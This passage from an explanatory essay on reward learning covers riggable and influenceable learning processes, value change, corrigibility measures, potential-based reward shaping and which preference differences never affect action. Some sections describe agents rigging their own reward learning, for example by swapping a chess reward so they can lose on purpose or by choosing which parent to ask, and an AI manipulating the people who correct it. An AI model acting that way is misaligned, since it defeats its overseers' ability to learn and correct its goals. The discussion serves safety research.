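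We can detect this by checking whether the helper can predict which way its beliefs will move. Before asking an honest question, it expects to end up certain of tea half the time and certain of coffee half the time, which averages to the 50 per cent it started with. Before asking the leading question, it can expect to end up certain of tea every time. A learner that can foresee such a change should have changed its beliefs already. The link between falling entropy and mutual information depends on the learner's expected beliefs averaging to its current ones. Choudhury and colleagues explicitly make a related assumption, that what the learner believes before it hears an answer does not depend on which question it is about to ask.

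A leading question could also make Ada actually want tea. The helper would then be right about what she wants now, but it would have learned nothing about what she wanted before, since she would have ended up wanting tea whatever her earlier preference was.

### Processes that the learner can steer

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg give a general treatment of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their main example is a child who must become either a banker or a doctor, and will decide by asking one parent and accepting the answer. Being a banker earns 10 points under the banker reward function, while being a doctor earns only 1 under the doctor reward function.

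A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to finding out a fact about the world. Let μ stand for a possible world, including what each parent would say if asked. There must be some fixed rule P(R | μ) that gives the right reward function R, or a probability for it, in every possible world, and the learner's beliefs after any history h of actions and observations must follow from it:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

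The learner's actions can change which worlds it rules out, but they cannot change which reward function is right in a given world.

Being unriggable is a weaker requirement. Write M(h) for the mixture of reward functions that the learner ends up with after history h. The process is unriggable if the expected final mixture,

Σ P(h | policy) × M(h)

is the same for every policy, and stays so from every point along the way. A process that fails this test is riggable, because the learner can push its own conclusions in a particular direction. Whether the child's process passes depends on what the child believes about the parents:

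| The child's belief | Expected mixture after asking the mother | After asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable, but influenceable |
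| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals which world the child is in. If the mother is sure to say banker and the father doctor, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and there is nothing to learn. If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't change the odds of either answer. But suppose the child is in a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother would make the child certain of banker, so banker must be the right answer in that world. By the same reasoning, asking the father would make doctor the right answer. No fixed rule can give both answers for the same world, so the process is influenceable.

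The four researchers also tested this in simulation, on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step subtracts 0.1 points from the agent's score. An agent that knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" walks to the mother first and then to the money, which earns it 9.5 points. It could have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. It makes the detour because its rule makes it certain only after it has heard an answer. Hearing the answer lowers its entropy from 1 bit to zero but gives it no information, because it could already predict what the mother would say.

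If both parents are sure to say doctor, the agent instead avoids asking. It stays undecided and goes for the money, which scores 4.9 when it weights the two functions equally. Judged by the doctor function, which it knows it would adopt if it asked, it earns −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. So a steerable learner may give up reward to reduce its entropy when there is nothing to learn, or keep entropy that it could easily remove.

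An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. Losing at chess on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. Measuring entropy or the expected mixture would not detect this manipulation, because the two reward functions remain equally likely and the coin still provides one bit about which one the agent will have.

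### Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the learner's actions cannot change the initial probability that each world is the real one. The converse is nearly true, and the example of the independent parents shows why. Suppose instead that the parents have a sealed letter that says either "banker" or "doctor", with equal probability. The child can ask only once, and whichever parent it asks will read the letter out. It has an even chance of hearing either word from either parent, as before, so it cannot tell the two situations apart. But with the letter there is a fact to discover, so the process is uninfluenceable.

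*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves a general version of this. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of worlds, that gives the same probabilities for everything the agent might observe and the same mixture after every complete history. The same behaviour is therefore optimal for both. Only a difference between the expected mixtures of two policies could prevent such a match, and an unriggable process has none. If the set of worlds is large enough, one can then assign a reward function to each world so that the averages equal the required mixtures.

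The match can look strange if we keep the original four worlds. Where both parents would say banker, the right function has to be one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. Where both would say doctor, it is the other way round, and where they disagree, it is half of each. After the mother says banker, the child is equally likely to be in a world where both say banker or one where only she does. Averaging the functions for those two worlds gives exactly the banker function:

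½ × (1.5 banker − 0.5 doctor) + ½ × (0.5 banker + 0.5 doctor) = banker

The child behaves as it would in the original story, but it is now learning about reward functions that nobody in the family holds. This is one reason for the "almost". The theorem preserves the mixture but not the original candidates or their probabilities.

An unriggable process of this kind can also become riggable when the child learns more. Suppose the child overhears that the mother will say banker. Asking her would now make banker certain, while asking the father would still leave the odds even, so the child can influence the result by choosing whom to ask. With the letter, overhearing the mother's answer would also reveal the father's, so it would make no difference which of them the child asked.

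An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one, however. A learner that never changes its mind is uninfluenceable, and so is one that reads the letter and does the opposite. The condition prevents the learner from choosing what counts as the right answer, but that answer may still have nothing to do with what Ada wants.

### When people change their minds

One way to make any learning process uninfluenceable is to define the right answer by what would have happened without the agent. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of an agent that must pursue whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent must instead pursue what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. According to the paper, though, a process that people can adjust while it runs will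 almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance.

This is a serious drawback, because people's values legitimately change in conversation. Suppose Ada has always bought the cheapest coffee. The helper tells her honestly how the growers live, and after thinking it over she decides she would rather have tea. The helper has influenced her, and it may have foreseen the result. But she might be grateful for the conversation, and the helper would be doing its job badly if it kept serving coffee because she would have wanted it had they never talked.

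We could try to keep the idea of a fixed answer by saying that Ada discovered what she had valued all along. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* argues that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs on evidence, including feelings of pleasure or disgust. In its example, someone enjoys escamoles and then feels disgusted on hearing that they are ant larvae. After thinking further, they partly discount the disgust, because most people dislike the idea of eating insects whatever else they value, which makes it weak evidence about this person's values.

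If this is right, a conversation may give Ada and the helper information about the same thing. But the diner in the example may have learned something about the food rather than about themselves, or their values may have changed. It is hard to think of an observation that would show which of these happened, yet the difference affects what the helper can claim to have learned. Ada's new answer is evidence about what she values now, but it is evidence about what she valued before only if the conversation didn't create those values.

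In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility* and the post that continues it, Harms (2024) tries to measure unwanted change in a person's values directly. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and manipulating those people would undermine this. The proposal compares two probability distributions over what the person will value, one for the policy the AI is considering and one for a policy of doing nothing. Their similarity is scored from 1, when they are identical, down towards 0. One possible score is exp(−D), where D is the relative entropy between them, measured with natural logarithms. The AI's overall score is this similarity multiplied by a measure of how much power it gives the person, so a policy that greatly changes the person's values loses most of its score.

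Suppose Ada is equally likely to end up wanting tea or coffee if the helper does nothing, and a leading question would raise the probability of tea to 90 per cent. D is then 0.368, and the similarity is about 0.69. The honest conversation about coffee growers would get the same score if it also raised the probability of tea to 90 per cent, because the measure depends only on how far Ada's values move, not on how they were moved or whether she is glad of it.

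Harms acknowledges this objection and says the measure would discourage an AI even from talking to someone about the history of philosophy. It might also encourage the AI to undo whatever someone had learned from it, so that their values returned to what they would otherwise have been. Using inaction as the baseline is also a problem, because if the AI did nothing, its owner might replace it with a system that manipulated them. The measure would then reward the first AI for producing the same result. Harms later abandoned the whole formula for a different reason, after finding that the part about power could reward an AI for making the world terrible.

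A better measure would penalise only the changes that Ada would not endorse. The helper would need to know which kinds of influence she welcomes to apply it, and that is a fact about her values. The helper would have to learn this from her too, perhaps in the same conversation that was changing her mind.

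## Which differences between value functions never change any action?

Some of what a helper could learn from Ada would not change anything it does. A preference is idle if it changes no action within a stated set of agents and circumstances. We have to state the set because the same preference can be idle in one set and affect actions in another. Ada's preference for tea over coffee is idle in a house that has only coffee, but not once somebody buys tea.

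Two value functions belong to the same equivalence class when they lead to the same choices in all the circumstances we consider. If we drop some of those circumstances, functions from different classes may end up in the same class, but functions already in the same class will stay together. Narrowing the circumstances can therefore increase the number of differences that never change any action, but can't reduce it.

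### Every possible gamble

A lottery is a gamble that gives each outcome a stated probability. Suppose Ada can compare any two lotteries, including ones that nobody will ever offer her. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if her comparisons meet certain conditions, she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U. One condition is that she never prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another is that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse her preference between them.

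The numbers in U are almost completely determined. Any other function V whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same way must have the form

V = αU + β

with α greater than zero. Changing α changes the unit of utility and changing β moves its zero point. Every other difference between two utility functions would show up in some choice between lotteries.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, gives a short proof. Suppose Ada likes cocoa less than tea but more than coffee. Some lottery between tea and coffee must then be exactly as good to her as cocoa for certain. If that lottery has a 70 per cent chance of tea, every function that represents her preferences must satisfy

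U(cocoa) = 0.7 × U(tea) + 0.3 × U(coffee)

Cocoa has to be 7 if tea is 10 and coffee is 0, and 27 if tea is 30 and coffee is 20. The same method works for champagne, which she likes more than tea. If tea for certain is as good to her as an even chance of champagne or coffee, then champagne has to be 20 on the first scale. We can choose the numbers for two outcomes freely, as long as the better one gets the higher number, and her choices fix the rest. Those two numbers set the unit and the zero point.

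People can easily make a mistake when moving the zero point by forgetting to shift one of the outcomes. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* uses an example in which vanilla ice cream is worth 3 points, chocolate 8, and no ice cream 0. A gamble with an even chance of chocolate or nothing is worth 4 points, so it beats certain vanilla. Adding 4 to only the two flavours makes vanilla 7 and chocolate 12, and vanilla now seems to beat the gamble by 7 to 6. But no ice cream must also rise from 0 to 4. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which beats vanilla by one point, as before.

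When a helper averages over several candidate value functions, changing the unit of only one can change the helper's choices, because it changes how much that candidate counts in the average. Moving one candidate's zero point doesn't affect those choices, since it shifts every option's average by the same amount. But it can affect a riggable learner that scores itself by whatever it ends up believing, because the learner would steer its beliefs towards a candidate whose scores had been raised.

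At this level, Ada's preference about the stars affects how she ranks outcomes. If she likes tea and an even number of stars, she prefers coffee with an even number of stars (100 points) to tea with an odd number (10 points). No one can offer her that choice, but the theorem assumes she has a preference about it.

### Every possible environment

Reward functions can differ in more ways without affecting any action, because reward can move from one step to another without changing the return. This matters in practice to designers of learning systems, who often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. This technique is called reward shaping, and the extra rewards can misdirect the agent.

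Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how an added reward can change which behaviour is best, using the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, moving forward and back again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the bicycle does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw this happen in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded their agent for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

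Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that cannot cause this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to a next state s' to

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, the bicycle gains 3 points for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so going in circles earns nothing extra.

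To see why this potential shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on. Each reward counts for less the later it comes, so the total is

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s1) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s2) and the third takes that away. After n steps, only two terms are left:

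γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0)

If γ is less than 1 and the run goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero. If the run ends, we give the end state a potential of zero, which also makes the term zero. The return of every run from s0 therefore changes by exactly −Φ(s0). A policy's expected return is an average over runs, so it changes by minus the average potential of the starting state. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this change is the same for every policy.

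A small example without discounting (γ = 1) shows the cancellation. An agent can move from the start to B for 2 points or to C for 1 point, and from either it then moves to the end for 0 points. The potential Φ is −4 at B and zero everywhere else.

| Route | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B, original rewards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Through B, shaped rewards | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 |
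| Through C, either way | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going to B now looks like a mistake if we consider only the first step, but the second step adds the 4 points back. If we also gave the start a potential of 5, both totals would fall by 5, to −3 and −4, and B would still be better by one point.

The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats two reward functions that differ only by shaping as equivalent even if the environment changes. Its method can then search all the equivalent versions for the easiest one to understand.

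Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except a change of unit, can make an agent choose a worse policy unless we assume more about the environment. The bicycle example suggests why. Without discounting, potential differences around any closed loop add up to zero. If some other extra reward adds up to more than zero around a loop, an agent in some environments will keep going round it.

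### Shaping and the zero point

Shaping is closely related to the zero point of utility. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the returns of two reward functions differ by a constant k on all runs from a state s exactly when the reward functions differ by shaping with Φ(s) = −k. A utility function over whole runs has a single zero point, but when we write the same values as rewards for single steps, we can spread a change in that zero point over the steps in many ways.

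In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show that all of a person's preferences between lotteries over whole runs determine the reward function except for its unit, the rewards for steps that can never happen, and any potential-based shaping that has the same potential at every possible starting state.

Narrowing the circumstances first makes a difference with the condition about starts. Suppose a helper begins each day in either the kitchen or the garden, and we give the kitchen a potential of 4 and the garden a potential of zero. Every run from the kitchen is now worth 4 points less. A person choosing between a day that starts in the kitchen and one that starts in the garden could therefore change their mind. The helper can't choose where it starts, so the difference never changes what it does.

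Shaping rewards with a potential can change which action an agent picks if the potential isn't zero where a run ends, and early users took too little care over this. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes an agent that can finish in one of two places. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the potential at the state before them is zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the wrong place whenever γ is above about 0.1. The error comes from the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is left over when a run ends after n steps and depends on where the agent finishes. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops removes this term, and the same should be done when a designer cuts every run off after a fixed number of steps.

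Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change an agent's behaviour. Suppose one route earns 2 points in two steps and another earns 1 point in four. With an extra point per step, the totals become 4 and 5, so the agent takes the longer route. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their journeys, notes that the constant is harmless only if episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. If the episode never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, adding a constant k per step is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. But an end state must have a potential of zero, so no potential can produce the constant when episodes end at different times.

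Shaping can also affect how quickly an agent learns, even though it doesn't affect which policy is best. A difference that never changes what an agent does once it has finished planning may therefore matter a great deal while it is still learning. Klassen points out that if we set each state's potential to the best expected return from that state, the best expected return after shaping is zero everywhere. In the example with B and C, the potential of the start would be 2 and the others zero. The reward would then be 0 for going to B and −1 for going to C, so the agent could immediately see how much of a mistake each step was.

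### One known environment

So far we have required two reward functions to agree whatever the transition probabilities are. If we know the environment and it won't change, there are more differences between reward functions that never change any action. Skalse and colleagues catalogue them.

One kind of difference is called S'-redistribution, where S' stands for the next state. Rewards may depend on which state an action leads to, but the agent chooses only the action, so it needs only the expected reward. Suppose a helper orders tea for Ada from a café that uses blue cups half the time and white cups otherwise. One reward function gives 10 points for tea in either cup, and another gives 20 points if the cup is blue and 0 if it is white. Both give 10 points on average for ordering tea, so every policy has the same expected return under either function.

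This stops being true if the café changes its cups. With 90 per cent blue cups, tea is still worth 10 points under the first function but 18 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the disagreement can be as large as we like. Suppose we want a function under which tea from the new café is worth −100. We need rewards x for blue and y for white that satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 10
0.9x + 0.1y = −100

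The solution is x = −127.5 and y = 147.5. A helper with this function would behave perfectly in the old café and refuse to order tea in the new one. Two different probability distributions always give a pair of equations that we can solve, so good behaviour in one environment guarantees nothing about an action whose outcome probabilities have changed. This result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If the reward for tea cannot depend on the cup, we cannot redistribute it between outcomes, although some shaping is usually still possible.

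S'-redistribution also lets us change the reward for any step with zero probability by any amount. Ada may have strong views about which drink the café should serve in a red cup, but if the café has no red cups, those views don't affect the value of ordering.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, S'-redistribution and a change of unit. Skalse and colleagues had left open whether any other differences preserve the ranking.

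An agent that always takes the best action doesn't need a complete ranking. Suppose the helper can make tea, cocoa or coffee, and compare these two functions:

| Drink | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 10 |
| Cocoa | 7 | −50 |
| Coffee | 0 | 9.9 |

The helper makes tea under both, so the other numbers are idle as long as it can always make tea. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one to the other an optimality-preserving transformation. In general, R2 is an optimality-preserving transformation of R1 if we can give each state a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action,

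expected value of [R2 + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are best under R1. Ψ(s) is then the best expected return from s under R2. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that we may pick any Ψ we like and adjust the rewards to fit, provided that the same actions remain the best. Here, Ψ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 once Ada has her drink. Tea reaches the limit of 10 and the other two drinks fall short of it.

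This class is much larger than the others, but its differences can start to affect action if the available options change or the helper sometimes makes mistakes. If the tea runs out, the first function leads to cocoa and the second to coffee. If the helper is a Boltzmann chooser with Ada's earlier reliability of 0.22, it makes coffee about 7 per cent of the time under the first function and nearly half the time under the second.

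Which differences are idle therefore depends on what has to stay the same:

| What has to stay the same in a known environment | Differences that are idle |
|---|---|
| The ranking of all policies | shaping, S'-redistribution and the unit |
| The choices of a Boltzmann chooser of known reliability | shaping and S'-redistribution |
| The best actions in every state | any optimality-preserving transformation |

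The unit matters to a Boltzmann chooser because doubling every reward makes its mistakes rarer. (An observer who doesn't know how reliable the chooser is faces a harder problem, because strong preferences and reliable choices can look alike.)

Optimality-preserving transformations are also unsafe for a helper that averages over candidates, because transforming one candidate can change what the helper does. Suppose the helper thinks Ada is equally likely to have the first function in the table of drinks or to be a coffee lover who gives coffee 10, cocoa 7 and tea 0. Tea and coffee then average 5 points each and cocoa averages 7, so the helper makes cocoa. Now replace the first function with the second, which has the same best action. Tea still averages 5, but cocoa falls to −21.5 and coffee rises to 9.95, so the helper makes coffee. Shaping and S'-redistribution don't cause this problem, as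 long as the helper's actions cannot influence which candidate is true, because they change every policy's expected return by the same amount or not at all.

### One agent with limited reach

Most of the results so far concern rewards that an agent could affect by acting differently. An agent may also have preferences about things it can't affect, and in 2014 Armstrong gave a simple condition under which these preferences never change its decisions. Suppose we add a function v to a utility function u. If v has the same expected value for every action available to the agent, u and u + v lead to the same decisions.

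The proof takes two lines. Let c stand for the expected value of v, which is the same for every action. For any two available actions a and b,

E(u + v | a) = E(u | a) + c
E(u + v | b) = E(u | b) + c

Both actions gain the same amount, so a is better than b under u + v exactly when it is better under u.

The condition is easiest to meet when v cannot vary. Armstrong's example is a function that has the same value in every universe that contains humans. Adding it to a human's utility function does not change how that human acts. Armstrong set aside acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other's actions.

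But v may also vary a lot, provided the agent can't change its average. Armstrong considers an agent that values each dollar equally and must choose between a sure $49 and an even bet on $0 or $100. The bet is worth $50 on average, so the agent takes it. He then adds a correction T, which cancels the effect of luck. When outside evidence changes the amount the agent expects to have, T adds or subtracts the difference to keep the total the same.

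| Situation | u | T | u + T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure $49 | 49 | 0 | 49 |
| Takes the bet, before the toss | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Takes the bet, coin lands heads | 0 | +50 | 50 |
| Takes the bet, coin lands tails | 100 | −50 | 50 |

With u alone, the agent does badly if the coin lands heads and well if it lands tails. With u + T, it is equally well off either way. Both versions take the bet, because T's expected value before the toss is zero. The same is true of any outside evidence, because the agent cannot predict which way its estimate will move, just as it cannot when it asks Ada an honest question. But T must depend only on outside evidence and not on the agent's own choice, or it could also cancel the difference between the bet and the $49.

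T isn't a utility function in the usual sense, because it depends on what the agent knew and when. The argument still works, because it depends only on v's expected value. That expected value may change over time or depend on what the agent did earlier, as long as it is the same for every option open to the agent at any one moment.

### The stars

Ada's preference about the stars meets Armstrong's condition. Let v be 100 if the number of stars matches her preference and 0 if it doesn't. The helper thinks the chance of a match is 50 per cent whatever it does, so the expected value of v is 50 for every action. When the helper was 80 per cent confident that Ada prefers tea, tea came to 58.5 points and coffee to 52.5. Without the stars they come to 8.5 and 2.5, so tea is still 6 points better. If an astronomer convinced the helper that the chance of a match was 90 per cent, the stars would add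 90 points to each option and the gap would still be 6. For the actions the helper can take, Ada's eight candidate functions therefore fall into four equivalence classes, each containing one candidate that prefers an even number of stars and one that prefers an odd number.

Ada's preference about the number of stars would be idle even if it were worth a million points, because the helper cannot influence that number. A very small influence would change this. If a machine could raise the chance of a match by one percentage point, running it would be worth 100 × 0.01 = 1 point, as much as putting the window in the right position. If it could raise the chance by ten percentage points, running it would be worth as much as getting the drink right.

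The preference must also be a separate term added to the rest of the value function. Suppose Ada liked tea when the number of stars was even and coffee when it was odd. The helper still couldn't change the number, but it would have a reason to learn it, because it can affect which drink she gets.

Armstrong's formula uses the expected value of v given that the agent takes an action, which can reflect more than what the action causes. Suppose damp air makes Ada's knee ache, and she tends to choose tea when it does. Her choice of tea is then evidence of rain, although it doesn't cause it. If she also cares about the weather, the expected value of the weather differs between tea and coffee, so the condition fails. Someone who judges actions only by what they cause would still regard her preference about the weather as idle when she chooses a drink. The two approaches agree about the stars, since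 choosing tea doesn't affect how many there are or provide evidence about it.

A similar condition holds when an agent makes a series of choices. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) considers adding a reward function F to any reward function R in an environment with known transition probabilities. F leaves the ranking of policies unchanged for every R exactly when all policies are equally good under F alone. Equivalently, in every state the agent can reach, all available actions have the same expected return under F. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes shaping as the set of rewards that never give one action an advantage over another, whatever policy the agent follows.

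Armstrong's condition guarantees that a difference is idle for every R, but a difference can be idle for a particular R without meeting it. Suppose Ada's helper already knows that tea is worth 10 points more than coffee, and we add 3 points for coffee. The extra term favours one action, so it fails the condition, but the helper still makes tea. If tea were ahead by only 2 points, the same term would make the helper switch to coffee.

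### Events with no probability

A preference can also be idle because the agent is certain that the situation it concerns will never arise. The statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory of choice in the 1950s that makes this precise. The theory, as Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, starts from a set of possible states of the world and a set of consequences. An act is a rule that assigns a consequence to each state, such as "tea if it rains, coffee if it doesn't". If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's conditions, those preferences determine the probability the person gives to each event.

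In this framework, an act determines what happens in each state but cannot change which state is the true one. If we treat the number of stars as part of the state, any points that depend on the number alone add the same amount to every act. This is true even if Ada can bet on the number. Suppose someone offers her a cup of tea if the number is even. Her choice may show how likely she thinks an even number is, but it doesn't affect her 100 points. The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a different answer because the stars were part of the outcome, so Ada could choose between outcomes with different numbers of them.

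Savage calls an event null if the person is indifferent between any two acts that differ only when the event happens. Suppose Ada is certain that the café will never serve her seawater, and she has two plans that differ only in what she would do if it did. She must regard the plans as equally good, even if one is sensible and the other foolish. An expected utility calculation gives the same result, since it multiplies the utility of whatever would happen in that case by a probability of zero.

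Savage's third postulate makes an exception for null events. According to *Notes Savage Foundations of Statistics*, a person who prefers one consequence to another in general must also prefer it given any event that is not null. So if Ada prefers tea to coffee, she must still prefer tea given that it rains, unless rain is a null event for her. Given a null event, she is indifferent between all acts, so she has no preference between getting tea and getting coffee.

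Preferences about null events and preferences about the number of stars are idle for different reasons. Ada thinks there is a one-half probability that the number of stars is even, so that isn't a null event, and she could have good reasons to accept or refuse a bet on it. Her preference about the number itself is idle because no act can affect the number. An agent might have complete control over what happens in a null event, but its plans for that event don't count because it gives the event zero probability.

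The probability has to be exactly zero. If Ada gave being served seawater a one-in-a-million chance, and a good plan would then save her 20 million points, the plan would be worth 20 points to her now, twice as much as getting the right drink. Treating an event as null is therefore a much stronger commitment than treating it as unlikely. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so if the café did serve her seawater, the theory would not determine what she should prefer.

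*Foundations for Structural Preferences* develops an alternative to expected utility theory for people who face surprises. In its example, someone assigns zero prior probability to battery-powered cars being viable. An expected utility maximiser must then be indifferent between a bet that only battery cars are viable and a bet that both they and a rival technology are, because each bet pays only if battery cars are viable. Under the alternative theory, the person can strictly prefer the second bet, so their preferences about an event they consider implausible can still affect what they choose. Preferences that never affect action under one theory of rational choice may therefore affect it under another.

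## Why may a formal model leave these differences out?

Once we have settled on a theory of choice and a set of circumstances, there is a short practical argument for leaving idle preferences out of a model:

1. The model exists to work out what an agent should do.
2. Value functions that differ only by an idle preference lead to the same actions in all the stated circumstances.
3. Therefore, merging those functions into one loses nothing that the model is for.

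For Ada's helper, this means merging "tea, open, even" and "tea, open, odd" into a single candidate, "tea, open", with their combined probability, and merging the other three pairs in the same way.

Skalse and colleagues make the idea precise. Let g be whatever we want to calculate from a reward function, such as the best policy, and let R* be the person's true reward function. A learner may settle on a different function R' as long as g(R') = g(R*). For a given choice of g, the learner's evidence is good enough if every reward function that fits the evidence passes this test.

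The first premise isn't true of every model. Bajgar and colleagues mention researchers who infer reward functions to learn what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. Ada's biographer might also want to know what she prefers about the stars, although nobody could act on the answer. The argument shows only that a helper can do its job without representing such a preference, not that Ada has no real preference.

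### Splitting the entropy

Let R be Ada's value function and C its equivalence class. Since R determines C, we can think of learning R as learning the class first and then learning which of its members is hers. Shannon's rule about stages, usually called the chain rule, then gives

H(R) = H(C) + H(R | C)

where H(R | C) is the uncertainty about R that would remain, on average, if the helper knew the class. Ada's eight candidates form four classes with probability 1/4 each, so H(C) is 2 bits. Each class has two equally likely members, which adds 1 bit. Of the helper's 3 bits of uncertainty, 2 bear on what it should do and 1 does not.

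The split also deals with duplicates, which made the total entropy depend on how the helper listed its candidates:

| The helper's candidates | Between classes, H(C) | Within classes, H(R given C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "Tea, open, even" split in two | 2 | 1.125 | 3.125 |
| 1,024 versions of each | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| The original eight, with tea at 90% | 1.469 | 1 | 2.469 |

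Adding versions that agree about every choice increases only the uncertainty within classes. H(C) falls when the helper learns something about the drink, as in the last row.

### Merging candidates in a mixture

The practical argument is about value functions taken one at a time, but a helper that doesn't know which function is Ada's acts on a mixture of the candidates. Two functions that lead to the same action on their own might still affect the mixture differently. Merging them is safe only if the helper would make the same choice whatever other candidates are in the mixture.

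Preferences like the one about the stars pass this test. Let candidate i have probability p_i and utility u_i + v_i, where v_i has the same expected value c_i for every action. The score of an action a is

Σ p_i × E(u_i + v_i | a) = Σ p_i × E(u_i | a) + Σ p_i × c_i

The last sum doesn't depend on a, so it adds the same amount to every action and we can drop it. The amounts c_i may differ between candidates. If the helper is 70 per cent confident that Ada prefers an even number of stars, and 60 per cent confident that the number is even, the stars add 100 × (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 54 points to both tea and coffee. The proof assumes that the probabilities p_i are the same for every action, so it fails for a riggable learner.

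Differences of scale don't pass. "Tea 10, coffee 0" and "tea 1, coffee 0" favour the same drink, but here is what happens when the helper thinks either of them equally likely as "coffee 5, tea 0":

| Mixed evenly with "coffee 5, tea 0" | Score for tea | Score for coffee | The helper makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea 10, coffee 0 | 5 | 2.5 | tea |
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | coffee |

The scale can matter even if the odds are not equal. If the tea lover's candidate has probability p, the larger scale leads to tea when 10p > 5(1 − p), which means p above 1/3. The smaller scale leads to tea only when p is above 5/6. Between these values, the helper's choice depends on the scale.

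In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) try to train an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", a plain average gives far too much weight to the theory with the bigger numbers. One of their methods therefore rescales the scores. It also subtracts each theory's average score across the available actions, but they point out that this subtraction never affects which action is chosen. A theory that is indifferent between all actions has no effect on the choice either.

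*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this test to define equivalence. Two reward functions are equivalent if, in every environment, they have the same optimal policies after we add any third reward function to both. Adding a third function has the same effect as mixing in another candidate, because multiplying the whole mixture by a positive number doesn't change any choice. The paper proves that two functions over states are equivalent in this sense only if they differ by a constant. We can then represent each class of equivalent functions by one member, such as the one that gives a reference state a reward of zero.

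When the environment is known, shaping and S'-redistribution also pass, and any difference that passes must, like them, have the same expected return under every policy. This is because an even mixture of R1 and its opposite, −R1, is zero, which makes every policy equally good. Replacing R1 with R2 changes the mixture to half of R2 − R1, and every policy is still equally good only if R2 − R1 has the same expected return under all of them.

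Two candidates can therefore share an optimal policy and still need to be kept separate. The same is true if they rank all policies, or even all lotteries, in the same order, as "tea 10, coffee 0" and "tea 1, coffee 0" do.

A helper can also merge candidates that differ in scale by averaging them. If "tea 10" and "tea 1" each have probability 1/4, the helper can replace them with "tea 5.5" at probability 1/2 without changing any score. But this average is correct only until the helper learns more. If Ada queues for an hour to buy tea, "tea 10" becomes more likely relative to "tea 1" and the average should rise, but a helper that kept only the average can't correct it.

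### How many bits can separate the classes?

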